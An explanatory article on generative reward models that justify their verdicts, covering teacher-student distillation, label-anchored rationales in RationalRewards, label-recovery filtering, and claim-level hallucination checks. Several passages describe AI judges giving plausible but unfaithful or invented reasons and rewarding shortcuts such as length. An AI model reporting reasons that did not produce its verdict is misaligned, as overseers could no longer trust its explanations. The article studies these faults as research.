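# Failures of generated rationales in AI reward models

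## Background: reward models that explain their verdicts

A reward model judges another model's outputs to help steer that model's training. Developers of chatbots and image generators use reward models because people cannot grade every output in a training run. Many reward models return only a number. A generative reward model first writes out its reasons, called a rationale (or a critique or justification), and then gives its verdict on which output is better. Many of these models learn to write rationales by imitating a larger model, and the rationales can be faulty. Some describe things that are not in the outputs, some support the output that people rejected, and some give a bad reason for the right choice.

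### From one human choice to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is used for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

A reward model learns from records of which answer a person preferred. In an invented example, a librarian asks a chatbot for a door notice saying that the library closes on Monday for repairs and reopens on Tuesday at 9. The chatbot writes two versions. Answer A reads, "The library will close on Monday for repairs and open again on Tuesday at 9." Answer B reads, "Dear readers, our library takes a short rest on Monday for repairs. We look forward to welcoming you back on Tuesday at 10!" A human annotator picks A because B gives the wrong hour. That choice is recorded as the preference label, but most datasets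 don't record the annotator's reason.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) describes the usual procedure, which has three stages. Developers first train the chatbot on good sample answers by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability that the model gives to each next word (or piece of a word) in the sample text. Then people compare pairs of the chatbot's answers, and a reward model learns from their labels. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot, now called the policy, toward answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

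The classic reward model reads a request x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). It learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the human chose A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

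The label doesn't show why A won. A gives the correct hour, but it is also shorter than B and has no greeting or exclamation mark. A model that favoured short, flat notices would fit this label perfectly. More labels help to separate the real reason from incidental differences, and Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, note that Meta used a million comparisons to train the reward model for Llama 2. They also warn that reward models overfit quickly to superficial features, and that the process can introduce biases such as a preference for longer answers.

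### What the reasons are for

A generative reward model might write of the two notices: "Both announce the closure, but B tells readers to come at 10, an hour after the library opens. A is better." Reinforcement learning still needs a numerical reward. One way to get it, described in *Reward Auditor* (2025), is to take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the letter naming the winner. Mahan and colleagues also allow the reward to be calculated from votes. If 24 of 32 sampled rationales favour a new answer over a fixed reference answer, the estimated preference is 0.75 and the reward is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. In both designs, the policy receives the number without the rationales.

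*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pairwise models, which choose between outputs, from pointwise models, which score each output by itself. It also describes a "semi-scalar" type that produces a critique and a separate numerical score.

Written reasons are meant partly to make a reward model's verdicts more accurate, and they seem to do so, though unevenly. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B before any training as a judge and found that reasoning in writing before choosing raised its agreement with the labels from 52% to 68% on a set of general requests. After training, reasons no longer gave an advantage on data similar to the training data. Models trained to give only a score or a verdict reached about 73–74%, as did the best model that wrote reasons. Another model, trained only to imitate those of its own rationales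 that had led to the correct verdict, stayed at 67%. On RewardBench, a standard test whose material differed from the training data, the best model with reasons scored 81.9% and the model trained to give only a verdict scored 78.9%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, ran a similar comparison with about 9,000 training examples. Training on reasons gave an average of 79.2% over three benchmarks, against 76.6% for training on answers alone, but about three quarters of the difference came from one benchmark.

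Whether critiques help also depends on which model writes them. Ye and colleagues attached a critique to each answer before a scoring model read it. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of a scorer built on a small base model from 55% to 75% on reasoning questions, while critiques from the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered it to 43%.

A second purpose of rationales is to let people inspect a verdict for mistakes that a score alone would hide. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names two and the other names three. The untrained judge chose the longer list, and its rationale repeatedly cited the extra detail as a strength but never addressed the request for two.

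Reasons can also guide a revision. A chatbot can't work out what to correct from a score of 1.3 for answer B, but it can from the comment "the hour should be 9". *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a loop for image generators. The reward model criticises a generated image and rewrites the prompt to address the defects, then the generator tries again with its parameters unchanged. On several benchmarks, the loop matched or beat reinforcement learning.

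### Why a larger model writes them

Human-written reasons would be the natural training data for a model that explains its verdicts, but they are expensive to collect. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA asked three to five people to judge each pair of responses and justify their choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, producing about 40,000 samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) that most preference datasets contain only labels.

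Developers therefore have a larger model, the teacher, write a rationale for each labelled pair. A filter removes rationales that fail some test, and a smaller model, the student, learns to imitate the rest through supervised fine-tuning. The simplest filter keeps a rationale if its verdict matches the label. In *RationalRewards*, the teacher has 32 billion parameters and the student has 8 billion.

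The student's input contains the request and the two answers, without the label. Its target is the teacher's rationale followed by the verdict, and training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(token t | request, answers, earlier tokens).

The sum gives every token the same weight. If the teacher wrote that answer B misspells "Monday" and the remark passed the filter, training would make that false remark more probable, just as it would for a true remark about the hour.

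### Rewarding the verdict alone

Outcome-only training uses no text from a teacher. The reward model writes several rationales for the same pair, a program extracts each verdict, and the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise (Chen and colleagues use −1 instead of 0). A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt, and it applies equally to every token in that attempt.

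Suppose a model makes four attempts at the library notices:

- B gives the wrong hour, so A is better.
- A is shorter, so A is better.
- B misspells "Monday", so A is better.
- B is warmer, so B is better.

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The last attempt gets −1.73, and the other three, which gave the decisive reason, the trivial one and the false one, each get +0.58.

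Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) state formally in *Judging the Justification* that the expected reward equals the probability of a correct verdict, so two judges that are right equally often can earn the same reward even if they give entirely different reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues add that a choice between two answers is easy to guess. A coin toss picks the better answer half the time, whereas a mathematics problem usually has so many possible answers that bad working rarely produces the right one.

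Rewarding verdicts also gives the model some indirect incentive to produce sound reasons, because over many pairs, checking the facts should lead to the human choice more often than guessing does. That incentive disappears wherever a shortcut predicts the human choice equally well.

Many developers combine imitation of a teacher model with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues first trained their model to imitate a teacher, then rewarded it for correct verdicts. Their 32-billion-parameter starting model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 89.5%, adding more detailed judging instructions raised it to 90.8%, and the full procedure, which starts with imitation, raised it to 91.4%. They call reinforcement learning alone insufficient, though it produced most of the gain in these results.

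### Teachers that see the label and teachers that do not

A teacher model can judge blind, given only the request and the two answers, or it can be shown the human choice before it writes its rationale, a practice called label anchoring.

When Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge pairs without seeing the correct answer, about a quarter of its rationales reached the wrong verdict, mostly on the harder conversational pairs. Discarding those would have left the student model short of hard examples, so the team gave each failed rationale and the correct answer to a second teacher, OpenAI's o3, which wrote a new rationale to match. A teacher that sees the label can cover every pair, but it argues for a conclusion it was given. Liu and colleagues used both kinds of rationale and noticed that those written with the answer in view sometimes contained shortcuts, especially on reasoning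 tasks. In *RationalRewards*, the teacher always sees the label, and a later check tests whether the label can be predicted from the rationale alone.

The effect on students of training on rationales written with the label known is hard to isolate. Mahan and colleagues trained one student this way. It matched their best model on familiar data, but on RewardBench it did worse than the same model before training. Knowing the label may not be the cause, because a student trained entirely on GPT-4's rationales, kept only where the verdict was correct, also did poorly. It scored 70.5% on RewardBench, against about 77% for students trained on the small model's own rationales. Mahan and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the rationales a student is trained on and those it would write itself, which fits both results.

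### Three questions about a rationale

A rationale can be wrong because its statements are false, because they do not support the verdict, or because they did not produce the verdict. These faults can occur separately and need different tests.

A reader can check whether a rationale is true by comparing it with the outputs. Anyone with the two notices can see that "B misspells 'Monday'" is false. Sun and colleagues split a rationale into single claims, check each against the evidence it cites, and check whether each conclusion follows from the claims supporting it. They score a conclusion no higher than its weakest premise.

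A true statement in a rationale may still not support the verdict. Answer A is shorter, at 15 words to 23, but the user didn't ask for a short notice. Sun and colleagues measure support with a worst-case calculation. Each criterion has a weight and a value between −1 (B is better) and +1 (A is better), and any criterion that the rationale leaves open takes the value least favourable to the verdict. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and brevity and tone have 0.2 each, a rationale that establishes only that B gives the wrong hour guarantees A a score of at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is positive, so the verdict holds whatever the values of the other criteria. A rationale that establishes only that A is shorter guarantees just 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the verdict could easily be wrong. The result depends on the weights, which someone has to choose. Sun and colleagues also score coverage, meaning whether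 the rationale mentions the differences that matter.

A rationale's reasons can be true and sufficient yet have had nothing to do with the choice. For example, a judge that always prefers whichever notice comes first might pick A and correctly cite the hour, then pick B and praise its warm tone when the order is swapped. Only swapping the order reveals that the first rationale didn't explain the choice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same distinction between explanations that readers find plausible and explanations that are faithful to the process behind a decision. The prompt in *RewardExplainer* (2026) covers only why a reward model preferred an answer, "not which response is actually better", and accepts needless length or a confident tone as possible causes.

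Researchers test whether explanations are faithful by changing a judge's input. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software, and varied only the tags naming the source of each summary. The tags were absent, correct, swapped, or replaced by a meaningless badge. Since the summaries stay the same, any systematic shift in the ranking or the explanation must come from the tags. The absence of a shift shows only that these tags did not affect the judge, so Tapwal, Kumar and Maple treat the test as a practical stand-in for faithfulness.

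With label anchoring, the third question applies only to the student. The teacher is given the verdict before it writes its reasons, so those reasons cannot have produced it. The student must reach a verdict without the label, and whether the reasons it has learned to write produce that verdict is an open question for each model.

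## Rationales written with the label in view, and the check that filters them

Wang and colleagues trained RationalRewards, their April 2026 image reward model, using Preference-Anchored Rationalization (PARROT). A single teacher model writes the rationales with access to the label and later checks them without it.

### What the teacher sees and writes

The labels came from existing datasets. EditReward provided 30,000 pairs of edited photographs, and HPDv3 and RapidData together provided 50,000 pairs of pictures generated from text prompts.

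In an invented example, the editing request is "Paint the bicycle green," and the source photograph shows a red bicycle in front of a bakery. Image A makes the bicycle green and changes nothing else. Image B also makes it green but turns the letters on the bakery's sign into scribble. A person preferred A.

The teacher is Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a vision-language model, meaning that it takes images as well as text as input. It receives the source photograph, both edited images, the instruction and a scoring guide. Near the end of the prompt is the line "Hint: human preference is:", followed by the label. The teacher then compares the images on four aspects:

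- text faithfulness, or how well the image follows the instruction;
- image faithfulness, or how well the rest of the photograph survives;
- physical and visual quality, which covers artefacts, impossible shadows and the like;
- text rendering, which applies only if the user asked for lettering.

For each aspect, the teacher writes a justification, scores both images from 1 to 4 (the prompt encourages decimals) and names a winner or a tie. It then writes a summary. The teacher skips image faithfulness for images generated from text alone, because they have no source photograph. A good rationale for the bicycle example would give both images about 4 for text faithfulness, mark B down on image faithfulness because of the sign, and prefer A overall.

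Wang and colleagues supply the hint because even strong models misjudge subtle visual details. They say that Gemini 3 Pro disagrees with people about 30% of the time, although their own results put the figure between 20% and 28%, depending on the benchmark. The teacher does worse, picking the human choice in only 64% to 76% of benchmark pairs without a hint, so roughly a quarter to a third of its unaided rationales would defend the wrong image. In *RubricRM*, a later reward model for images, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show the label to their teacher for a similar reason, to keep the teacher's own judging skill from limiting the quality of the training examples.

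### The bound behind the method

PARROT's mathematical justification treats the rationale as a latent variable, something that influenced the data but that nobody recorded. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* had already described step-by-step reasoning this way in 2023, as the problem of sampling text that plausibly leads from a given question to its given answer. In a preference dataset, the question x is the user's request with the two images, the answer y is the label, and the rationale z is missing.

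A student that writes a rationale before its verdict could reach the human's verdict by way of many different rationales. Its overall probability of doing so is a sum over all of them:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Here P(z | x) is the probability that the student writes z after seeing the images, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that it then gives the verdict y. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible rationales. Variational inference, a standard technique in statistics, replaces it with a quantity that is easier to work with and never larger. The trick is to draw rationales from a helper distribution q(z | x, y), which may depend on the label, and to correct for the difference between these rationales and the student's own. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the sum, and using the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the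 logarithms, gives the evidence lower bound:

log P(y | x) ≥ E_q[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

The first term on the right, the prediction term, is an average over the teacher's rationales. It is high when the student, given the images and a rationale, is likely to choose what the human chose. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the student, without seeing the label, would write each rationale as often as the teacher does. It grows when the teacher writes rationales that the student would rarely write.

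Suppose the student has only two possible rationales for the bicycle pair. With probability 0.3 it writes that B has ruined the sign, after which it picks A 90% of the time. With probability 0.7 it writes that B has the brighter green, after which it picks A 10% of the time. Its overall chance of picking A is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. If the teacher always mentions the sign, the prediction term is log 0.9, or −0.105, and the divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.204. Subtracting the divergence from the prediction term gives a bound of −1.309, which is log 0.27, slightly below the true value of log 0.34. If training raises the student's probability of mentioning the sign from 0.3 to 0.8, the bound rises to log 0.72 and the student's chance of picking A rises to 0.74.

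Each stage of PARROT corresponds to a part of this formula. Prompting the teacher with the label produces q. The check is meant to raise the prediction term by removing rationales from which the label does not follow. Supervised fine-tuning then reduces the divergence by making the student more likely to write the teacher's rationales. This is the only way to reduce it at that stage, because the teacher's rationales are already fixed.

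The check is the part of the method that matches the bound least closely. The prediction term contains the student's probability of giving the right verdict, while the check relies on the teacher's. The check also only passes or fails a rationale, so one that makes the label barely the most likely answer counts as much as one that makes it certain. The student's training target includes the verdict as well as the rationale, so fine-tuning raises the prediction term too, and therefore pushes up the whole bound for any given set of rationales. The filter changes which rationales are in that set.

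The same mathematics implies an ideal teacher, which PARROT does not try to reach. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the bound to tasks such as mathematics and coding, with a helper model that sees an "answer hint". It shows that the bound becomes exact when the helper writes each piece of reasoning in proportion to P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), which is how often the unaided model would write it multiplied by how often it then leads to a correct answer. In the bicycle example, this product is 0.27 for the sign and 0.07 for the brighter green, so an ideal teacher would mention the sign 79% of the time and the brighter green 21% of the time, even though the brighter green usually leads to the wrong choice.

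Zhou and colleagues train their helper toward this ideal and also weight each sample by two factors. The first is the share of answers following from the sample that are correct. The second compares the text's probability under the model without the hint to its probability under the helper with the hint, so reasoning that is likely only when the answer is known gets less weight. PARROT has no equivalent of the second factor. Its teacher is a separate model that gets no further training, and its filter does not check whether the student could have produced a rationale from the images alone. Mahan and colleagues suspected that this kind of mismatch was why their students did poorly on unfamiliar data.

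An earlier paper, *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), also treats rationales as latent variables. It reports that the bias of variational methods caused serious problems, and it uses a method based on Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling instead.

The bound also does not account for whether a rationale is true. Wang and colleagues call a rationale valid if it contains enough information to predict the preference, a property they name predictive sufficiency. If the false remark "B has cracked the bakery window" were as probable as the true remark about the sign and led the student to A as reliably, the bound would be the same for both.

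### What the check reads

The filter is a label-recovery check, which keeps a rationale only if a model that does not see the label can infer it from the rationale. Wang and colleagues write it as a function that equals 1 when the human label is the teacher's most probable answer given x and z, and 0 otherwise:

C(x, y, z) = 1 if argmax P_teacher(y′ | x, z) = y

They define x as the two images and the user's request, so the formula, taken literally, gives the teacher the images again along with the rationale.

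The prompt for the check, printed in the paper's appendix, lists no images, although the prompts for writing rationales and for scoring single images both list theirs. It contains the user's instruction, a sentence introducing an "evaluation of two edited images", the full rationale, and the question of which image is preferred overall. The teacher can answer A, B, or "Tie". According to a note below the prompt, the teacher must predict the preference from the rationale alone. The check therefore most likely uses only text, and the formula is probably inaccurate.

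A model that sees only the text can't compare "the sign is illegible" with the actual sign. It can judge only which image the text favours, and an invented defect in B favours A as much as a real one would. The rationale also includes its scores and the winner of each aspect, which may give the answer away even if the justifications contain nothing useful. Wang and colleagues say in the paper that the filter rejects hallucinations, but on their project page they say that it removes "inconsistent explanations", which describes the printed prompt better.

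The "Tie" option makes the check somewhat stricter. Every training pair has a winner, so a rationale fails if the teacher answers "Tie" after reading it. If the teacher had to choose A or B, about half of these rationales would pass by chance.

Kan and colleagues filter rationales differently. Their teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chooses and weights the criteria for each request, then scores both images on each one from 0 to 4. A program first discards rationales with missing criteria, scores out of range or weights that do not add up to 100%. It then computes the weighted totals and keeps the rationale if the image the human chose has the higher total. Suppose the teacher gives following the instruction a weight of 50%, preserving the scene 30% and realism 20%. If A scores 4, 4 and 3 and B scores 4, 1 and 3, the totals are 3.8 and 2.9, and the program keeps the rationale if the human chose A.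 This comparison uses only the numbers, so a rationale could pass even if its text described a different photograph.

*PinSieve* (2026) describes a system for sorting content by quality in which a reviewing model receives the image, the teacher's rationale and the human decision. The reviewer assigns each rationale a category, such as faithful, confabulation, forced rationalization or spurious feature focus, which determines whether the rationale is kept, repaired or dropped. Because the reviewer has the image, it may notice that the cracked window mentioned in a rationale is not there. But it also has the human decision, so it cannot test whether the rationale alone is enough to recover that decision, and the decision may sway it as it may sway the teacher. PARROT's check and this review therefore cover different faults, and a developer could run both.

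### How many rationales survive

About 72% of the rationales pass PARROT's check, which leaves 57,600 of the original 80,000 pairs. The editing data shrink from 30,000 pairs to about 21,600, and the text-to-image data from 50,000 to about 36,000. Both sets shrink by exactly the same proportion, so the separate counts may have been calculated from the overall rate. They are not evidence that the two tasks produce equally good rationales.

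Wang and colleagues take the 72% pass rate as a sign that the anchored rationales are largely coherent, but the number is hard to interpret without a comparison. Although the teacher's prompt always included the answer, the same model could not recover that answer from more than a quarter of the rationales. Without any hint, the teacher agrees with people on 64% to 76% of benchmark pairs. If the hints had no effect, the pass rate might therefore still have been near 72%. The training pairs could be harder than the benchmark pairs, in which case the hint did more than this suggests. The paper does not report a pass rate for rationales written without the hint, which would settle the matter.

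Among the rejected rationales, Wang and colleagues describe three common faults:

- **Visual hallucination.** The teacher describes something that the images do not contain, and this leads to the wrong prediction once the hint is gone. Their example is a rationale that praises "a clear sunset in the background" of an image without a sunset.
- **Label-ignoring rationales.** The teacher favours the image that the human rejected, in spite of the hint. This happens mostly when the two images differ only slightly in quality.
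- **Vague reasoning.** The teacher offers general praise or criticism, such as "Both images are of reasonable quality", which fits either choice.

The paper does not report what share of the rejects had each fault, how the team sorted them, or how many they looked at. Hallucinations could account for most of the roughly 22,400 rejected rationales or hardly any. The list also covers only rejects, so it doesn't show how often the same faults occur among the rationales that the student learned from.

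To answer that, people would have to compare a sample of the surviving rationales with the images, and Wang and colleagues report no such audit. They say in their limitations section that they have not done a comprehensive bias audit, and that the student inherits the teacher's blind spots, for instance in fine-grained physics or culturally specific aesthetics. The 72% is therefore the rate at which one model could recover labels from rationales it wrote, and the proportion of the 57,600 surviving rationales that are true is unknown.

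PARROT drops each pair whose rationale fails the check. If rationales that ignore the label come mostly from pairs with subtle differences, the filter removes a disproportionate number of those pairs, and the student gets less practice on them. Chen and colleagues had avoided a similar loss by having a second teacher write a new rationale for each failed pair.

### What the ablation can show

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to find out what that part contributes. They trained a second student without PARROT, using the same 8-billion-parameter base model and the same amount of data. This student learned by direct distillation, which means it imitated the teacher's ordinary output. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the human choice. MMRB2 stands for Multimodal RewardBench 2.

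| Model | MMRB2, text-to-image | MMRB2, editing | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (8B) | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Direct distillation (8B) | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Teacher (32B) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |

RationalRewards beats direct distillation on every test, by 6.8 points on MMRB2 text-to-image and by 17.3 on GenAI-Bench editing. On MMRB2 text-to-image, direct distillation left the student 2 points worse than the base model. RationalRewards scores at least as high as its teacher on all five tests, though some of those margins mean little. EditReward-Bench has only 133 samples, so a 2-point lead is a difference of fewer than three samples.

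Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the rationalization process, not from access to a larger teacher. Their claim about the teacher is well supported, since the distilled student had the same teacher and did much worse. Their claim about the process is less clear, because the process combines anchoring with filtering and the ablation removes both together.

If the teacher, working without labels, misjudges 30 pairs out of 100, direct distillation trains the student on 70 right verdicts and 30 wrong ones. Filtering alone would remove the 30. Anchoring alone would correct many of them, but not those where the teacher ignored the hint. Either step would give the student far fewer wrong verdicts, so either might account for most of the improvement. The paper doesn't report results for two other students that could have separated the effects, one trained on unanchored rationales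 that pass the check and one trained on anchored rationales without any check.

The human labels are a confounder too. Direct distillation, as described, doesn't use them, while PARROT uses them in both the hint and the check. Some of the gain may therefore come from the 57,600 human verdicts rather than the reasons attached to them. A control for this would train the same base model on the same pairs with labels alone. The closest comparison in the paper is with EditReward-7B, which outputs a score without reasons. It reaches 67.2% on MMRB2 editing and 65.7% on GenAI-Bench editing, while a version of RationalRewards built on the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches 68.5% and 75.7%. That favours written reasons, clearly on GenAI-Bench and barely on MMRB2, but the two models also differed in training data and methods.

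Training on label-conditioned rationales might also improve consistency, not just accuracy. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) measures how consistent a model's final answer is with its own rationale. Students that had imitated label-conditioned rationales scored about 9 percentage points higher than the same model without training, and 7 points higher than a model trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone. The paper attributes this to the close match between rationale and label in the training data. That is plausible, but a teacher that doesn't see the label also tends to write rationales that match its own verdict, so imitating those rationales might have worked as well.

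Newer models have outscored RationalRewards. Kan and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter models score 72.0% and 75.4% on the two parts of MMRB2, and 74.1% on GenAI-Bench text-to-image. They also anchor the teacher to the label, but their teacher, base model, data and filter differ from PARROT's, and they add a round of reinforcement learning. The higher scores therefore do not show that checking numerical totals is a better filter than checking text.

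### From pairs to single images

An image generator in training needs a score for each picture it makes. According to Wang and colleagues, a model trained only on comparisons often fails at scoring single images because it comes to depend on a second image for comparison.

They therefore added a step called pointwise projection. The teacher gets one image of a pair, with the source photograph if there is one, and scores it on the same four aspects. It also gets the surviving rationale for the pair as a "relevant comment", to point it to defects already found. The student then trains on pairs and single images together. Each pair should yield two single-image examples, and the 21,600 editing pairs do yield 43,200. The 36,000 text-to-image pairs yield only about 55,000, and the paper does not explain the missing 17,000.

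Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound no longer applies here, but argue that the new rationales inherit their quality from the filtered ones. They describe no second filter, although they could easily have checked whether the two separate scores for each pair ranked the images as the human did. The student therefore learns to score single images, which is its task when it is used to train a generator, from examples that were not themselves checked.

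Wang and colleagues expect two faults at this step. One is calibration drift, where the order of two images is right but the absolute scores are wrong. Both bicycle pictures might score above 3.5, even though one has a ruined sign. The harm depends on how the scores are used. Their reinforcement learning algorithm compares each score with the average for the same prompt, so an error that adds half a point to every score cancels out. The loop that revises prompts instead uses a fixed threshold and generates a new image only if some aspect scores below 3.0, so an image that deserves 2.8 but gets 3.3 goes uncorrected. To limit the drift, they use a detailed scoring guide with decimal scores.

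The other expected fault is that an image's score depends on which image it was compared with. Suppose the green paint in image A has also spread to the bicycle's chain. Next to B and its ruined sign, A looks good and the comment praises it. Next to a flawless image C, the comment would focus on the chain. The teacher might then give A 3.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. To prevent this, the prompt instructs the teacher to treat the comment as a hint, never to mention it, and to "act as if you assess by your own judgement". This removes any mention of the comparison from the text, but the comparison may still influence the score, and that influence becomes harder to notice. Scoring one image with comments from several pairs would measure the effect. The paper reports no measurement of either fault.

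The single-image scores are still useful. When Wang and colleagues used them to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev, its overall result on the UniGenBench++ benchmark rose from 61.0 to 70.3, compared with 66.5 with scores from the 32-billion-parameter teacher. Another generator, SD-3.5-Medium, improved from 60.7 to 70.6 overall, but its text-rendering result fell from 15.2 to 10.1, even though text rendering is one of the four aspects that RationalRewards scores.

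## Hallucinated content

A rationale contains hallucinated content when it includes a claim about the judged outputs that inspecting them shows to be false. The claim "B has cracked the bakery window" is hallucinated because the window in image B is intact. Invented merits count as well as invented flaws, even when the rationale reaches the right verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade medical text, lists misdescribed answers and fabricated flaws among the ways such judges fail.

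### What counts as an invention

Other mistakes can look like hallucinated content but need different tests. A judge can weigh true facts badly. If the green in image B really is brighter, a rationale that prefers B for its colour despite the ruined sign describes both images correctly but gives colour too much weight. A judge can also be wrong about the world. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and one answer is "Sydney". A rationale that praises this answer for correctly naming Sydney reports the answer accurately, so finding the mistake requires an outside source, such as an atlas.

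Missing a flaw is different from hallucinating content, though the difference can be small. A rationale that never mentions the bakery sign has only missed a flaw. If it adds that "B leaves everything else unchanged", it also makes a false statement about B, which counts as hallucinated content.

Judges can miss many flaws while inventing none, so counting only invented flaws would overrate them. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark paper on engineering problems, planted one defect in each of 120 clean solutions. Half were one-digit slips and half were conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula. Four language-model judges saw each altered step and, separately, the original step. They labelled at most about a third of the conceptual defects as errors, but raised no false alarms.

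Wang and colleagues' example, a rationale that praises a sunset in an image without one, is easy to classify as hallucinated. A rationale that assigns a real flaw to the wrong output is harder to classify. If the scribbled sign is in B, the claim "A has turned the sign into scribble" is false of A and counts as hallucinated. A checker that searched both images for a scribbled sign would find one and wrongly pass the claim, so the checker has to test each claim against the output it refers to.

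Whether an exaggeration counts as a hallucination depends on its wording. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example from CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to point out errors in code. The code was supposed to open a file only if it was inside one permitted folder. CriticGPT correctly flagged the folder check as insecure, but it also flagged opening the file in read mode as a possible source of vulnerabilities. The code does open the file in read mode, so the critique describes the code accurately but exaggerates the risk. Similarly, "the sign is badly damaged" is a judgement of degree, while "not one letter is legible" is a hallucination if the first letter has survived.

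A false statement may also have no bearing on the verdict. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark for moral judgements about images, applies the label "hallucinated-visual" only if the rationale bases its verdict on content that is absent from the image or contradicted by it. A rationale that mentions a nonexistent cat on the doorstep, then prefers A because of the sign, would not get the label. A wider definition that counts any false statement about the image suits training data better, because a student model would learn to write such false details too. Hallucination rates measured under the two definitions are not comparable.

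### Why recovering the label cannot establish truth

The label-recovery check catches inventions mainly when they favour the wrong output, because an invented flaw in the rejected output helps a rationale pass. If the rationale had praised the preferred image for the imaginary sunset, it would probably have passed.

Keeping only rationales that favour the labelled output may do little to reduce the rate of invention. In a hypothetical set of 100 rationales, 15 contain an invention, and 10 of those 15 still favour the labelled output. If the filter keeps 72 rationales, including these 10, the invention rate falls from 15% to about 14% (10/72). Picking 72 rationales at random would leave it at 15% on average.

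The general rule is

rate after = rate before × (pass rate of rationales with inventions ÷ overall pass rate).

In the example, two thirds of the rationales with invented content pass, compared with 72% of all rationales, so the filter barely separates them from the rest. If only 3 of the 15 passed, the share of passing rationales with invented content would drop to about 4%. If all 15 passed, it would rise to 21%, and filtering would have made the data worse. The example's 72% pass rate matches PARROT's, but nobody has measured the other numbers for PARROT, so any of these outcomes is possible there.

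### Checking claims one at a time

A checker needs access to the outputs to test whether a rationale is true. A common method splits the rationale into atomic claims, each small enough to be either true or false. For example, "The bicycle is green and stands left of the door" becomes one claim about colour and one about position. A second model then compares each claim with the image, and the score is the share of claims that the image supports.

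Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, used this method on safety guards, models that decide whether an image with text is harmful and explain why. They dropped opinions and hypothetical statements before checking the rest. Across four datasets, two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL and a range of methods for writing rationales, the images supported between 55.6% and 81.4% of the claims. Claims about attributes and relations were unsupported considerably more often than claims about basic visual facts.

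More accurate verdicts did not reliably come with truer descriptions. DeepEyes, a method that lets the model inspect parts of an image with tools, raised the larger model's accuracy on one dataset from 69.3% to 82.8% but lowered its share of supported claims from 80.6% to 74.1%. With plain step-by-step reasoning, the larger model (32 billion parameters) had a lower share of supported claims than the smaller one (7 billion) on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points.

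The larger model was better at interpreting what it saw, though. Wang, Zhao and colleagues took the rationales without visual errors and checked whether they gave the right reason for calling the content harmful or harmless. The larger model, again with plain reasoning, scored 7 to 14 points higher. They also call wrong reasons hallucinations, but under the definition used here these are poor judgements of true facts. Visual errors and wrong reasons showed opposite trends with model size, which is a good reason to count them separately.

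These rates do not transfer directly to reward models. Safety guards judge one item rather than a pair, and "unsupported" includes claims the verifier could not confirm and any true claims it misjudged. A rate per claim also differs from a rate per rationale. If 80% of claims are true and each rationale makes five independent claims, about 67% of rationales contain at least one false claim. A 20% rate per claim is therefore far worse than the earlier example's 15 rationales in 100.

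Splitting a text into claims and checking those claims can each introduce errors. In *OmniHallu* (2026), a system for finding hallucinations in image captions and mismatches between prompts and generated images, GPT-4.1 lists the claims. On 300 samples, its lists covered an average of 92% of the claims that people had listed. Claims missed at this stage are never checked. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in text, then verifies objects, while three vision-language models vote on attributes and relations, and another model combines the results. A developer could apply the same procedure to rationales about images.

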